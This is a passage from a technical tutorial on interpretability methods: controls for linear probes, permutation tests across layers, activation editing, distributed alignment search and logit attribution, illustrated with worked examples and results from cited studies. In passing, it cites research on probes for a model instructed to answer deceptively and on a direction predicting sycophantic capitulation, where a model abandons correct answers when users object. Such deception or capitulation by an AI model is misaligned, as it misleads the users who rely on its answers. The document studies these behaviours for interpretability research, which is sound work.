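The large MLP beats the linear probe by 0.1 points on the real task and by over 20 on the control task, so its advantage on the real task may come from memorising. This is a good reason to start with a linear probe. But MLPs were better at finding which word each word in a sentence depends on, even after Hewitt and Liang tuned them for selectivity, so a linear probe can miss information stored in a non-linear form.

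Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues object in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) that the control task is too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences, but in the control task it must always be one or the other, so the best possible solution is a lookup table. The objection seems right about how to interpret selectivity. A selectivity of 26 doesn't mean that 26 points of accuracy come from knowledge of grammar. Selectivity is still useful for choosing between probes that score about the same on the same activations.

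The idea also applies to shortcuts other than word identity. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning would lead to the right answer. Patching in activations from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could do well just by distinguishing early activations from late ones. One control shuffled the labels only among activations at the same position, so that position still predicted the label but nothing else about the activation did. All 50 real probes did better than their controls, by an average AUROC of 0.284 on one model and 0.263 on the other.

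**Untrained networks.** Alain and Bengio's untrained digit network showed that random layers can make information easier for a probe to read. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses randomly initialised networks in a test similar to a permutation test, in place of shuffled labels. Probes on every layer of the language model BERT predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than guessing. But when the researchers trained the same probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, the real model's results were not statistically distinguishable from the copies' at any layer. The real model's advantage was larger in the later layers, so a larger sample might have shown a statistically significant difference there.

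It matters which weights are randomised. The same paper probed a small language model, Pythia-160M, for the latitude and longitude of places, keeping the trained token embeddings and randomising only the layers above them. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, meaning the predictions accounted for 45% of the variance in the coordinates. The random layers reduced this to about 0.38 by the final layer. The trained model's final layers did significantly better than the random ones, so training had at least made them preserve the information. If the researchers had randomised the embeddings as well, the comparison would have mixed the effect of the layers with the information already in the embeddings.

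**Raw inputs.** A powerful enough classifier could always recover from the input whatever a probe finds, so the useful comparison is with a classifier as simple as the probe. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) probed for ten emotions in written descriptions:

| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 10.0 |
| Shuffled labels | 10.6 |
| Linear classifier on word frequencies | 54.6 |
| Probe on token embeddings | 54.5 |
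| Probe on layer 11 | 63.6 |

The layer-11 probe beats guessing by 53.6 points, but counting words accounts for 44.6 of them. Only the remaining nine points need an explanation in terms of the network's layers.

Even with simple inputs, this control tests something different from probing an untrained network. Suppose the probe predicts whether two input bits differ. A linear classifier on the bits can get at most three of the four cases right, so a probe that gets all four from a later layer shows that the layers have made the answer easier to read. But a random MLP layer with a handful of neurons will usually do the same, which only a probe on the untrained network would reveal. The random layer usually moves the four cases into general position, where a linear probe can fit any labels.

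For longer prompts, a much weaker language model can stand in for the raw input. Jalal-Kamali ran the 100 prompts through a one-billion-parameter Llama model that had not produced any of the responses. A probe on its activations reached 0.72, presumably because ambiguous prompts tend to get clarifying questions and even a small model represents ambiguity. The large model's 0.866 should therefore be compared with 0.72 rather than 0.5. Jalal-Kamali acknowledges that even this gap could partly reflect the large model's better representation of the prompt, rather than anything specific to its upcoming decision.

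A probe sometimes does worse than a baseline that doesn't use the model's activations. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) tried to read from a model's activations what would have followed from an option the model didn't choose. On pairs of matched cases, the probe got both right 2.0% of the time, while a baseline that used only the text and the model's choice got both right 19.5% of the time. The probe failed to extract information that was available in the prompt, so its low score is weak evidence that the network lacked that information.

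### Correcting for the number of sites

The dead salmon in the paper's title comes from a 2009 experiment. Researchers put a dead fish in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found regions whose activity seemed to respond to the people's emotions. They had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests.

Probing many sites also produces false positives by chance. If we test 120 layer-position sites at a 5% threshold and none encodes the feature, we'd expect six false positives. If the sites were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95¹²⁰ = 99.8%.

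The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false positive at 5%, each site needs

p ≤ 0.05 / 120 = 0.00042

With m shuffles, p cannot be smaller than 1 / (m + 1), so this takes at least 2,399 shuffles at each site, or 287,880 repetitions of the fitting procedure in total. With that minimum, a site passes only if none of its shuffles matches or exceeds the real score. By this standard, Jalal-Kamali's 200 shuffles were too few, because the threshold for 20 layers is 0.0025 and the smallest possible p-value was 0.005. A peak of 0.866 is very unlikely to be luck, but the layer-by-layer p-values alone don't establish that.

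Testing the maximum over sites is cheaper:

1. Shuffle the labels once, and use that same shuffle at all 120 sites.
2. Fit and score a probe at every site, and record only the highest score.
3. Repeat 199 times to get 199 maxima.
4. For each site, count the maxima that are at least as high as its real score. Add 1 and divide by 200.

The resulting p-value already accounts for the search. A site passes at the 5% level if at most nine of the 199 maxima equal or exceed its score, because (9 + 1) / 200 = 0.05. This takes 23,880 repetitions in total, about a twelfth of what a Bonferroni correction would require.

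Brain-imaging researchers use this method to test thousands of points at once. *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement* explains that a false positive occurs somewhere exactly when the highest score passes the threshold, so controlling how often that happens by chance controls the risk of any false positive. Using the same shuffle at every site also preserves the similarity between sites. Neighbouring layers have similar activations and tend to score high by chance together, so 120 sites give fewer than 120 independent chances of a false positive. Bonferroni ignores this and is stricter than it needs to be.

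However, the scores should be comparable across sites. *GLOW* (2026), a paper on brain images, warns that the places with the most freedom to fit the data will otherwise produce most of the maxima. In probing, this could happen if only 200 of 1,000 prompts are long enough to have a tenth token. Chance accuracies at that token would have a standard deviation of about 0.035, compared with 0.016 elsewhere, and would make the threshold too high for every other site. One can avoid this by subtracting each site's average shuffled score and dividing by the standard deviation of its shuffled scores before taking the maximum.

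*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) shows the size of the effect in practice. It probed four models for whether their answers to medical questions were correct. With shuffled labels, the average AUROC over all layers was 0.488, close to the 0.5 expected by chance, but the best layer averaged about 0.56 across the models and question styles and reached 0.622 in one case. Probes trained on the real labels scored 0.71 to 0.77, which is still higher, though by a smaller margin than a comparison with 0.5 suggests.

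Even if the best site passes the test, its accuracy tends to be too high, because picking the highest score favors sites that scored well partly by chance. To avoid this bias, the analyst can choose both the site and the penalty on the inner folds, then report the site's accuracy on the outer folds.

### Reading a curve of accuracy by layer

Jalal-Kamali's probe accuracy starts at 0.63, reaches 0.74 at layer 20, and stays between 0.83 and 0.87 from layer 36 to layer 76. The rise suggests that the distinction becomes easier for a linear probe to read at the last token of the prompt. It doesn't show that the model makes its decision by around layer 36, because everything needed to predict the distinction could already have been present at earlier positions or in a non-linear form.

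Exactly which layer scores highest rarely means much. With 100 items, an accuracy of 0.87 has a standard error of about 0.034, so the layers on the plateau are hard to tell apart. For later experiments, Jalal-Kamali sensibly used a layer from the middle of the plateau instead of the highest-scoring one.

The ranking of layers can also depend on what the probe is able to memorise. Hewitt and Liang compared linear probes on ELMo's two layers and on an untrained network:

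| Activations | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

Probes for parts of speech are most accurate on the first layer, and on the second they are barely more accurate than with random weights. But the control task shows that words are easier to identify in the first layer, which may account for its small lead. The second layer does nearly as well with less help from word identity.

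A probe's accuracy can rise or fall across layers even when the property it is meant to detect is absent. Braun trained probes to tell apart two groups of texts that were both supposed to be new to the model, so they differed only in surface features such as topic or style. Accuracy still varied between layers by up to 29.1 points. In a simulation where the first layer contained a surface difference and later layers only added noise, accuracy fell steadily from 0.754 to 0.657. Measuring the same control at every layer therefore gives a much more informative baseline than a flat line at 50%.

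An AUROC well below 0.5, such as 0.3, differs from one near 0.5 because the direction does separate the classes but ranks them in the wrong order. This can happen when the training and test items come from different sources. Heidari and colleagues fitted their direction on short statements about who the model was talking to, then tested it on real conversations and benchmark questions. The direction scored below chance at several layers, especially in the Olmo models.

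The same study shows why a fall in the curve doesn't mean the network has discarded the information. In one Nemotron model, the AUROC at the last token fell from about 0.8 in the earliest layers to around chance. But when the researchers averaged the probe's score over all the tokens in the prompt, the middle layers did separate the two kinds of prompt.

A plateau in probe accuracy is just as ambiguous, because information that layer 36 writes to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it. A probe can find that information at layer 76 equally easily whether or not any later layer uses it.

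## Testing whether the network uses the probed direction

To test whether the network uses the information a probe reads, the analyst changes the activation along the probe's direction, runs the rest of the network, and compares the output with a prediction made beforehand.

### Three ways to edit an activation

In these formulas, w is a direction of length 1.

**Removal** sets the activation's coordinate along w to zero:

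h′ = h − (w · h) w

If the network needs the coordinate, its performance should fall. But zero can be an unusual value. If the coordinate normally lies between 8 and 12, removal creates an activation that never occurs, and the network may fail for that reason alone. Moving the coordinate to its average m avoids this:

h′ = h − (w · h − m) w

The directions of a probe with several outputs usually aren't perpendicular, so removing them one after another can leave some of the information in h. The analyst instead finds perpendicular unit vectors that span the same space, makes them the columns of a matrix B, and computes h′ = h − BBᵀh. The number of columns is the rank of the edit.

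A later layer can also write the information back into the residual stream. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) prevented this by removing their direction at three points in every layer.

**Shifting**, usually called steering, adds a chosen amount β to the coordinate:

h′ = h + βw

If a probe's weight vector w doesn't have length 1, the smallest edit to the activations that changes its prediction by δ is δw / (w · w). With weights (1.2, 1.6), raising the prediction by 1 means adding (0.3, 0.4). A successful shift shows that the direction can influence the output, but not that the network normally uses it, because a large shift can produce activations that no real input would.

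**Exchange** gives one input, the base, the coordinate of another, the source:

h′ = h_base + (w · h_source − w · h_base) w

Take w = (0.6, 0.8), a base activation of (3, 1) and a source activation of (−1, −3). Their coordinates along w are 2.6 and −3, so the edit adds −5.6 × (0.6, 0.8) to the base activation, giving (−0.36, −3.48). The coordinate along w is now −3, and the coordinate along the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6) is still 1.8. Exchange is the most demanding of these tests because the hypothesis must predict a particular new answer for each pair of inputs. With removal, any drop in performance can seem to confirm the hypothesis.

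### Othello-GPT

An early successful test used Othello-GPT, a small transformer that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained it on lists of moves, without showing it a board or giving it the rules. Small non-linear probes could predict from its activations whether each square was empty, black or white. The team then edited the activations until the probe classified a disc as the opposite colour. The network's predicted moves mostly changed to those that were legal on the edited board, even for boards that no legal game could reach.

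Linear probes had done much worse at reading the colours. In 2023, Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found that the problem was the labels. The network predicts moves for both players, and it represents each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. Linear probes worked well when the discs were labelled this way, and shifting activations along the probes' directions changed the predicted moves as expected. A linear probe may therefore perform poorly because the analyst has chosen the wrong variable.

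### Random directions as controls

Almost any edit can do some damage, so the analyst should run the same test on random directions as a control. The control has to match the rank of the edit. If the analyst removes three directions, each control should remove three random ones.

The control should also change the activation by as much as the edit being tested. An activation of length 28 in a 768-dimensional stream typically has a coordinate of about 28 / √768 = 1 along a random direction. If its coordinate along the probe's direction is 5, removing that direction moves the activation about five times as far as removing a random one. A fairer control either uses random directions along which activations vary about as much as they do along the probe's direction, or moves the activation the same distance as the original edit.

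In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran controls of both kinds to test whether models trained on images use image-related representations when they reason about text. Their direction was the difference between a model's average text and image representations. Removing it from one layer of the model Chameleon-7B lowered accuracy on written navigation puzzles by 27.6 points but raised accuracy on logical expressions by 5.6 points. General damage to the model would probably have lowered accuracy on both tasks.

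They also removed the direction from the model's first eight layers and compared the effect with that of removing random directions that took as much out of the activations. Removing the real direction lowered the score on navigation puzzles by 15.2 points more than the score on logical expressions. For the random directions, this difference averaged −1.9 points, with a standard deviation of 3.6.

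The number of random directions limits the strength of the evidence, just as the number of shuffles does in a permutation test. If none of 22 random directions matches the real effect, p = 1/23, or 0.043. One of the models had only five such controls, so its p-value can't be below 1/6.

### Learning a direction from interventions

An analyst can also search directly for a direction that works in exchanges, instead of starting from a probe. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) for this purpose. DAS needs a candidate algorithm with a named intermediate variable, because the algorithm determines the correct output after each exchange.

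Their smallest example is a two-neuron network that outputs True only if both of its inputs are 1. The hidden layer rotates the inputs by 20°, and the network outputs True if the two activations add up to more than 1.8. For the base input (0, 1) the activations are (−0.34, 0.94), and for the source (1, 1) they are (0.60, 1.28). Giving the base the source's first input should change the answer to True. Copying only the first neuron's activation fails, because 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, which is below the threshold. The first input is stored along the direction (0.94, 0.34), which involves both neurons. Replacing the base's component along that direction with the source's gives (0.60, 1.28), which adds up to 1.88, so the network outputs True.

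DAS finds such directions by gradient descent:

1. Choose a base and a source input. Run the candidate algorithm on the base, but with the variable's value from the source, and record the answer.
2. Run the network on both inputs, and exchange the activations' coordinates along k perpendicular directions.
3. Adjust the directions to make the recorded answer more likely, keeping the network's weights fixed.
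4. After many such pairs, test the directions on new pairs. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of exchanges that give the algorithm's answer.

Geiger and colleagues tried this on a network that takes four objects and outputs True if both pairs are equal or both are unequal. For the input (A, A, B, C), the left pair is equal and the right pair isn't, so the answer is False. If an exchange makes the left pair count as unequal, the answer should become True. In the first layer of a network with 16 neurons per layer, exchanging values along learned directions gave the right answer every time, while exchanging groups of individual neurons gave it at most 73% of the time. Those are the best of three runs, scored on the training pairs. When the researchers searched instead for a variable representing the identity of the first object, accuracy stayed near 50%, which is chance.

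The analyst has to choose k, although *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a version that learns it too. The search also has a lot of freedom in a wide enough network. DAS raised accuracy above chance even in untrained networks with hidden layers far wider than their 16-number input, so it is worth running the same search on an untrained copy.

### Why an unpenalised probe can point the wrong way

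The ridge regression formula shows how a probe can decode well along a direction that has almost no effect. Suppose the activations and the target both have mean zero, and describe each activation by its coordinates along the principal components. Because these coordinates are uncorrelated, the regression splits into a separate problem for each component. If z is an item's coordinate along one component and f is its target value, the weight w on that component minimises

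the sum over items of (wz − f)² + λw²

Setting the derivative to zero gives w × (the sum of z² + λ) = the sum of zf. Dividing both sides by the number of items n gives

w = covariance / (variance + λ/n)

where the covariance is the average of zf, and the variance is the average of z². An ordinary least-squares probe has λ = 0, so it divides by the variance alone.

Suppose n = 400 and the target has a standard deviation of 1. A noise component with a standard deviation of 0.01 has no true relationship with the target, but in a sample its covariance will typically be about 0.01 × 1 / √400 = 0.0005. Now compare it with a real component that has a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of 0.8 with the target, and so a covariance of 1.6:

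| | Noise component | Real component | Angle between probe and real component |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | 0.0005 / 0.0001 = 5 | 1.6 / 4 = 0.4 | 85° |
| λ = 4 | 0.0005 / 0.0101 = 0.05 | 1.6 / 4.01 = 0.4 | 7° |

Without a penalty, the probe points almost entirely along the noise. This barely affects its predictions, because the noise coordinate is tiny. For a typical item, the noise contributes 5 × 0.01 = 0.05 to the probe's output, and the real component contributes 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. But an exchange along this probe's direction moves the real coordinate only about 0.6% of the way from the base's value to the source's. With the penalty, the exchange moves that coordinate 98% of the way. The stream of a real network can have hundreds of such noise components.

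Emneby and colleagues, who derived this result, compared both kinds of probe with DAS. Besides their toy transformer, they studied Llama-2-7B on the birth years of 8,000 people, using prompts that gave a person's name followed by "was born in 19". Exchanging activations between two people's prompts should move the model's average predicted decade to that of the person whose activations were inserted. Intervention loss is the squared error between the output after an edit and the output the edit should have produced.

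| Model | Method | Decoding error | Intervention loss | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy transformer | Least squares | 0.00009 | 0.214 | 89.8° |
| | Ridge | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 28.9° |
| | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | Least squares | 0.07 | 13.7 | 84.7° |
| | Ridge | 0.25 | 7.1 | 26.3° |
| | DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 | 0° |

With no edit, Llama's loss was 13.7. Editing with the ridge probe's direction cut it nearly in half, so even the better direction gave only partial control.

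They fitted and scored these probes on the same data. The toy dataset contains every possible sequence of up to eight tokens, so there are no others to test on. The choice matters more for Llama, because 8,000 examples are few for 4,096 weights. In a separate check with an 80/20 split, the least-squares probe's error was 0.05 on its training data and 0.38 on the rest, while the ridge probe's error was nearly the same on both. Held-out testing would therefore have revealed the problem with the Llama probe, but not with the toy one, which still decoded about ten times better than ridge on held-out sequences.

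In the toy result, a single component with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ held 91.5% of the probe's squared weight. Sampling noise can't explain this, since nothing was sampled, but variation that small may just be rounding error. Dividing by the variance inflates it in the same way, whatever its source.

Training a probe with a penalty doesn't guarantee that the network uses the direction the probe finds. As λ grows, the probe's weights become proportional to each component's covariance with the target, and a component can covary with the target for reasons unrelated to the network's computation. Emneby and colleagues tried a range of values for λ and kept the one with the lowest intervention loss. Anyone who chooses λ this way should report the final loss on pairs that weren't used to choose it.

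### Probed directions with little effect

Several other studies from 2026 edited what their probes had found, and the effects were often small. *Decodability is Not Causality* removed sparse-autoencoder features from Gemma-2-9B after telling it to answer factual questions deceptively. Removing 16 to 54 features that ranked highly both for matching the probe and for influencing the answer flipped 13% to 27% of the True/False answers. Removing features that ranked highly only for matching the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. Yet removing the probe-only features changed the probe's score about five times as much as removing the features that ranked highly on both. Darade and Thorat also found a gap between what could be decoded from their digit-extraction networks and what the networks used.

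The comparison is a little unfair, because the researchers chose the shared features partly for their influence on the answer. When they ranked features on half the data and tested them on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12.2% versus 8.5%. Matching the probe still did much better than chance, so the probe had detected something relevant.

In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), Rodrigues and Kang studied a 27-million-parameter network that solves Sudoku and mazes by repeatedly updating two internal states. Linear probes on one of these states predicted with about 88% accuracy whether a Sudoku cell broke a rule. Zeroing that whole state at every step cut the share of correct cells by 19.3 points, so the network needed the state. But removing the probes' directions did no more harm than removing random directions of the same rank, so the network did not need those particular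 directions. The 88% may also overstate how well the probes work if few cells break a rule, because a probe that always predicted "no violation" would then score high too.

A direction can pass a significance test and still have no detectable effect when removed. Aamir and Bin Adil looked for a direction that predicts whether a model will abandon a correct answer when a user objects. They compared episodes in which the model changed its answer with episodes in which it didn't, always for the same question, so that difficult questions couldn't produce the difference. In seven of eight models, the direction beat a threshold based on shuffled labels. They also required an AUROC of at least 0.70, which only three models reached, and they tested removal on held-out questions in three models:

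| Model | AUROC | Change in abandoned answers (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 0.632 | −2.1 | −5.9 to +2.1 |
| Llama-8B | 0.710 | +1.4 | −2.0 to +4.8 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.778 | −4.8 | −8.3 to −1.2 |

They conclude that a probe's quality, not its statistical significance, predicts whether removing its direction has an effect. Three models are too few to establish this, and the interval for Qwen-1.5B includes the full effect seen in Qwen-7B. As a control, they cite the lack of effect in Qwen-1.5B, whose direction had failed the 0.70 test. Removing random directions from Qwen-7B would have better tested whether the drop came from general damage.

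### The dispute over dormant pathways

A successful exchange can also mislead. As Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), editing a direction can create an effect through a route the network doesn't normally use. They illustrate this with a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units:

hidden activations = (x, 0, x), output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

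The third unit carries the signal. The first varies with the input but has no influence on the output, and the second could influence the output but is always zero. Suppose we exchange the coordinate along (0.707, 0.707, 0), using a base input of 1 and a source input of 5. Changing the coordinate from 0.707 to 3.54 adds 2 to each of the first two units, which gives (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as it should be after a successful exchange. The first unit supplied the information about the source, and the edit passed it to the second unit, which raised the output from 1 to 5.

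Emneby and colleagues argue that copying only coordinates that occur in real inputs limits this risk. This rules out extreme values along the direction, but it isn't enough by itself, because the source's coordinate in this example also comes from a real input.

The problem can easily arise in the neurons of an MLP layer. In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer has 3,072 neurons and writes to a 768-dimensional stream, so at least 2,304 perpendicular directions among the neurons don't affect the layer's output. Makelov and colleagues propose splitting a direction into a part that the next matrix maps to zero and a part that affects its output, then repeating the exchange with only the second part. If the effect disappears, it depended on variation that the network can't normally use.

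They used DAS to find directions for the order of the two names in indirect-object prompts. The table shows how much of the logit difference each exchange removed, where anything above 100% means that the model favoured the other name on average:

| What they exchanged | Logit difference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
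| The same, without its ignored portion | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its ignored portion | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Swapping one direction in the MLP layer had a large effect, although swapping the entire layer had almost none. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect in the stricter test.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who invented DAS, dispute this interpretation in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They argue that the test can reject a good direction. In the toy network, the third unit, (0, 0, 1), carries the signal, and the portion of it that the output reads is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Using this portion in the exchange formula changes the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5.

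That result depends on leaving the shortened vector at its new length. Rescaling it to length 1 gives the activations (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5. But the suspect direction has the same readable portion after rescaling, so it also passes. A network with one output number can't show whether the test works. Makelov and colleagues note that rotating the hidden units would make the suspect direction the normal route, and that a similar rotation in a real model would have to mix the activations of different parts.

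The GPT-2 results are more informative, and the two groups agree on most of the numbers. Wu and colleagues also flipped about 4% of answers by editing the MLP layer, and 70% by editing the residual stream. They regard 4% as a failure to find anything, in a model that gets over 90% of the prompts right. Makelov and colleagues reply to this kind of objection that circuits often spread a signal over several parts, so a part can matter if editing it removes half the logit difference, even when few answers flip. They are right that counting flipped answers can understate a part's role. But exchanging the whole layer had no effect, which still suggests that this direction isn't part of the normal computation, unless another direction in the layer usually cancels it.

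Wu and colleagues make a stronger point about a second experiment, on factual recall, in which Makelov and colleagues learned a direction from one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction has thousands of adjustable numbers, so success on the one example used to fit it is very weak evidence that the network uses that direction. Both sides' arguments support testing directions on unseen pairs, comparing each one with an exchange of the whole activation, and being more suspicious of directions among MLP neurons than of those in the residual stream.

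### Why unrestricted maps prove too much

DAS assumes that a variable lies along straight directions. If the network stores it along a curve, the analyst could first pass the activations through an invertible non-linear function, swap coordinates there, and convert the result back. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that with no limit on this function, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves it.

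The proof assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, that different inputs produce different activations, and that at every layer some activation leads to each possible output. The network also needs enough neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order. Under these conditions the function can act as a lookup table. It can identify the input from the activation, store the values the algorithm needs, and convert them back into an activation that produces the required output.

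Sutter and colleagues found this in practice when they tested a simple algorithm for the indirect-object task on Pythia, a 410-million-parameter language model that begins to learn the task at around training step 3,000. An eight-layer non-linear map reached nearly 100% interchange intervention accuracy at every stage of training, even when the model's weights were still random. A linear map came close only in the fully trained model.

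The result is a good reason to start with linear maps, but it doesn't show that networks store everything linearly. Someone with evidence for a curved representation can still use a non-linear map, provided that the same map does much worse on an untrained network. If it fits the trained and untrained networks equally well, its success is not evidence of what training produced.

### What a null result means

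If removing a direction does not change the measured behaviour, the network did not need that coordinate at that place to produce it. The network may still use the same information, because there might be another copy elsewhere in the stream, a later part might compensate for the loss, or the probe's direction might be mostly noise, as in the 85° example above.

The information may also be spread across more of the network than the edit changes. Wu and colleagues looked for the order of the names in each attention head in layer 8 of GPT-2 small, but editing any single head flipped no answers. Editing the combined output of the layer's heads flipped about 48%.

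The measure can also hide an effect. When Rodrigues and Kang zeroed one of their network's states on mazes, the share of correct cells changed little. But the share of valid paths fell by 32.5 percentage points, because a few wrong cells are enough to make a path invalid.

A null result should therefore come with a confidence interval. Aamir and Bin Adil's interval for Llama-8B excludes a reduction as large as the one in Qwen-7B, so it is evidence against an effect of that size. Their interval for Qwen-1.5B doesn't exclude such a reduction, so that result is better described as inconclusive.

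Two tests help explain a null result. One is to train a new probe on the edited activations. If it still decodes the quantity, the edit left the information in place. The other is to swap the whole activation at the same site. If that changes the answer but editing the direction alone doesn't, the network uses something there that the probe missed. If neither changes the answer, the network may not use that site, or it may have a backup.

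## Tracing a probe score back to the parts that produce it

Once an edit has shown that the network uses a probe's direction, the probe can help locate the circuit. We can use simple arithmetic to calculate how much each part added to the probe's score.

### Splitting the score by part

The activation h that the probe reads is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier heads and MLP layers, so its dot product with w splits in the same way:

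w · h = w · embedding + the sum over earlier heads and MLP layers of w · output

Layers with fixed biases add a constant term, as does the probe's own b. Take the activation h = (3, 1) and direction w = (0.6, 0.8) from the earlier examples, and suppose these outputs add up to h:

| Part | Output | Term in the score |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, −0.5) | 0.2 |
| First MLP layer | (0.5, −0.25) | 0.1 |
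| One attention head | (0.5, 2) | 1.9 |
| All other parts | (1, −0.25) | 0.4 |
| Total | (3, 1) | 2.6 |

The head supplies 73% of the score, so it is the obvious part to investigate first. But the split is exact for any direction, including a random one, so it is not evidence that the direction matters.

A large term may also be the same on every input. Suppose the head's term averages 1.9 for one class and 1.8 for the other, while the other parts' combined term averages 0.4 and −1.2. The head then accounts for most of the score but almost none of the difference between the classes. It is usually better to break down the difference in score between the class averages, or between the two members of a matched pair. The parts' contributions to that difference also add up exactly. Saurez, Sengar and Har did this with pairs of prompts in *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026), using the difference between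 the final activations of two answer tokens as the direction. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, their largest terms came from heads in layers 9 to 11, where a gradient-based method also found the most important heads.

### Splitting a head's term by source token

A head's output at position i is a sum over the positions it attends to, so its term splits again. The amount that comes from position j is

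A(i, j) × (w · W_OV x_j)

where A(i, j) is the attention weight and x_j is the stream vector at j, after normalisation. The head's 1.9 might break down like this:

| Source token | Attention weight | w · W_OV x_j | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.70 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| Second | 0.20 | 9.0 | 1.80 |
| Third | 0.10 | 0.3 | 0.03 |

The head gives 70% of its attention to the first token, but nearly all of its contribution comes from the second. This is common because many heads put spare attention on the first token of a text. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) found that 55% of the heads in a GPT-2 model gave the first token at least 30% of their attention.

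The formula assigns credit to positions rather than input tokens. By the time the head reads position j, earlier heads may have copied information there from other tokens. *DePass* (2025) addresses this by splitting every activation into one piece per input token, starting at the embeddings, and tracking the pieces through all the layers. Projecting the pieces onto a probe's direction then gives a score for each input token.

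Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, used source-token scores to see what their probes relied on. The probes read the outputs of individual heads and predicted how two things in a sentence were related, for example that a bridge crosses a river. In one correct prediction, the high-scoring tokens included "crosses", which states the relation, and "Bridge", which only tends to appear in sentences about that relation. A probe that relied mainly on words like "Bridge" would be using a shortcut. By a deliberately strict criterion, only 5% to 8% of the probes' errors fitted this pattern. Popovič and Färber note that the scores explain the probe's decision, not the language model's own computation.

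### Splitting an output logit

The same sum works for the network's output, where researchers call it direct logit attribution. For a logit difference, w is the right answer's unembedding vector minus the wrong answer's, and the sum includes every part of the network.

The complication is the final normalisation, which divides the stream by a number that depends on all the parts together. In models that use the root mean square, ρ, for this,

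logit difference = (w · embedding + the sum over all heads and MLP layers of w · output) / ρ

with the normalisation's learned weights folded into w. To keep the sum exact, the analyst records ρ during the run and treats it as a constant.

Suppose the final stream is (7, 1), made up of (6, 0) from part A and (1, 1) from everything else, and let w = (1, 0). Then ρ = √((49 + 1) / 2) = 5 and the logit difference is 7 / 5 = 1.4. With ρ fixed, A contributes 6 / 5 = 1.2 of this and the rest contributes 0.2. If we delete A and let the network normalise what is left, ρ falls to 1 and the logit difference becomes 1, so the deletion lowers it by only 0.4. Deleting the rest instead leaves (6, 0), with ρ = 4.24 and a logit difference of 1.41, slightly higher than before. The two deletion effects add up to about 0.39, far less than 1.4.

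Fixing ρ therefore gives terms that add up, but they don't predict what would happen if a part were missing. Baroni and colleagues compared each head's term in GPT-2 small with the effect of deleting that head's output from the final stream. On average, the two differed by 49% of the typical deletion effect. In a version of the model that they had fine-tuned to work without normalisation, the discrepancy was zero. They measured single logits. The discrepancy may be smaller for logit differences, because any error that affects both answers equally cancels.

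Adding up the terms and comparing the total with the real output is a good check on the code. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) got a total within 0.05 of the real logit difference on average, a gap small enough to be rounding error in 16-bit arithmetic. A much larger gap usually means the code leaves out a bias or uses the wrong scale.

In a small network, the sum can quickly narrow the search. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) applied it to 50 small transformers that predict the rank of an elliptic curve, a measure of how many rational solutions it has. The second MLP layer's average contribution was 3.2 times the first MLP layer's and 7.5 times a single head's, so the researchers then studied that layer's neurons. An MLP layer's term splits by neuron in the same way, and each neuron contributes its activation times the dot product of w with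 its output weights.

### What the sum can miss

The sum counts only what each part writes directly along w, so it misses indirect effects. In the induction circuit, for example, the previous-token head adds nothing to the sum at the final position because it writes at an earlier one, even though the circuit fails without it.

Gao and Gao measured this gap in a study of how language models label sentences with invented words after seeing a few labelled examples in the prompt. In Qwen3-4B, "reader" heads in layers 21 to 29 collect the labels of examples that match the new sentence. When the researchers changed the prompts to favour the other label, direct attribution assigned only 27% of the change in the logit difference to attention in those layers. But in a similar test, patching in the outputs of twenty readers reproduced almost 60% of the change. About a third of the readers' effect went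 straight to the logits, and the rest passed through later heads and MLP layers.

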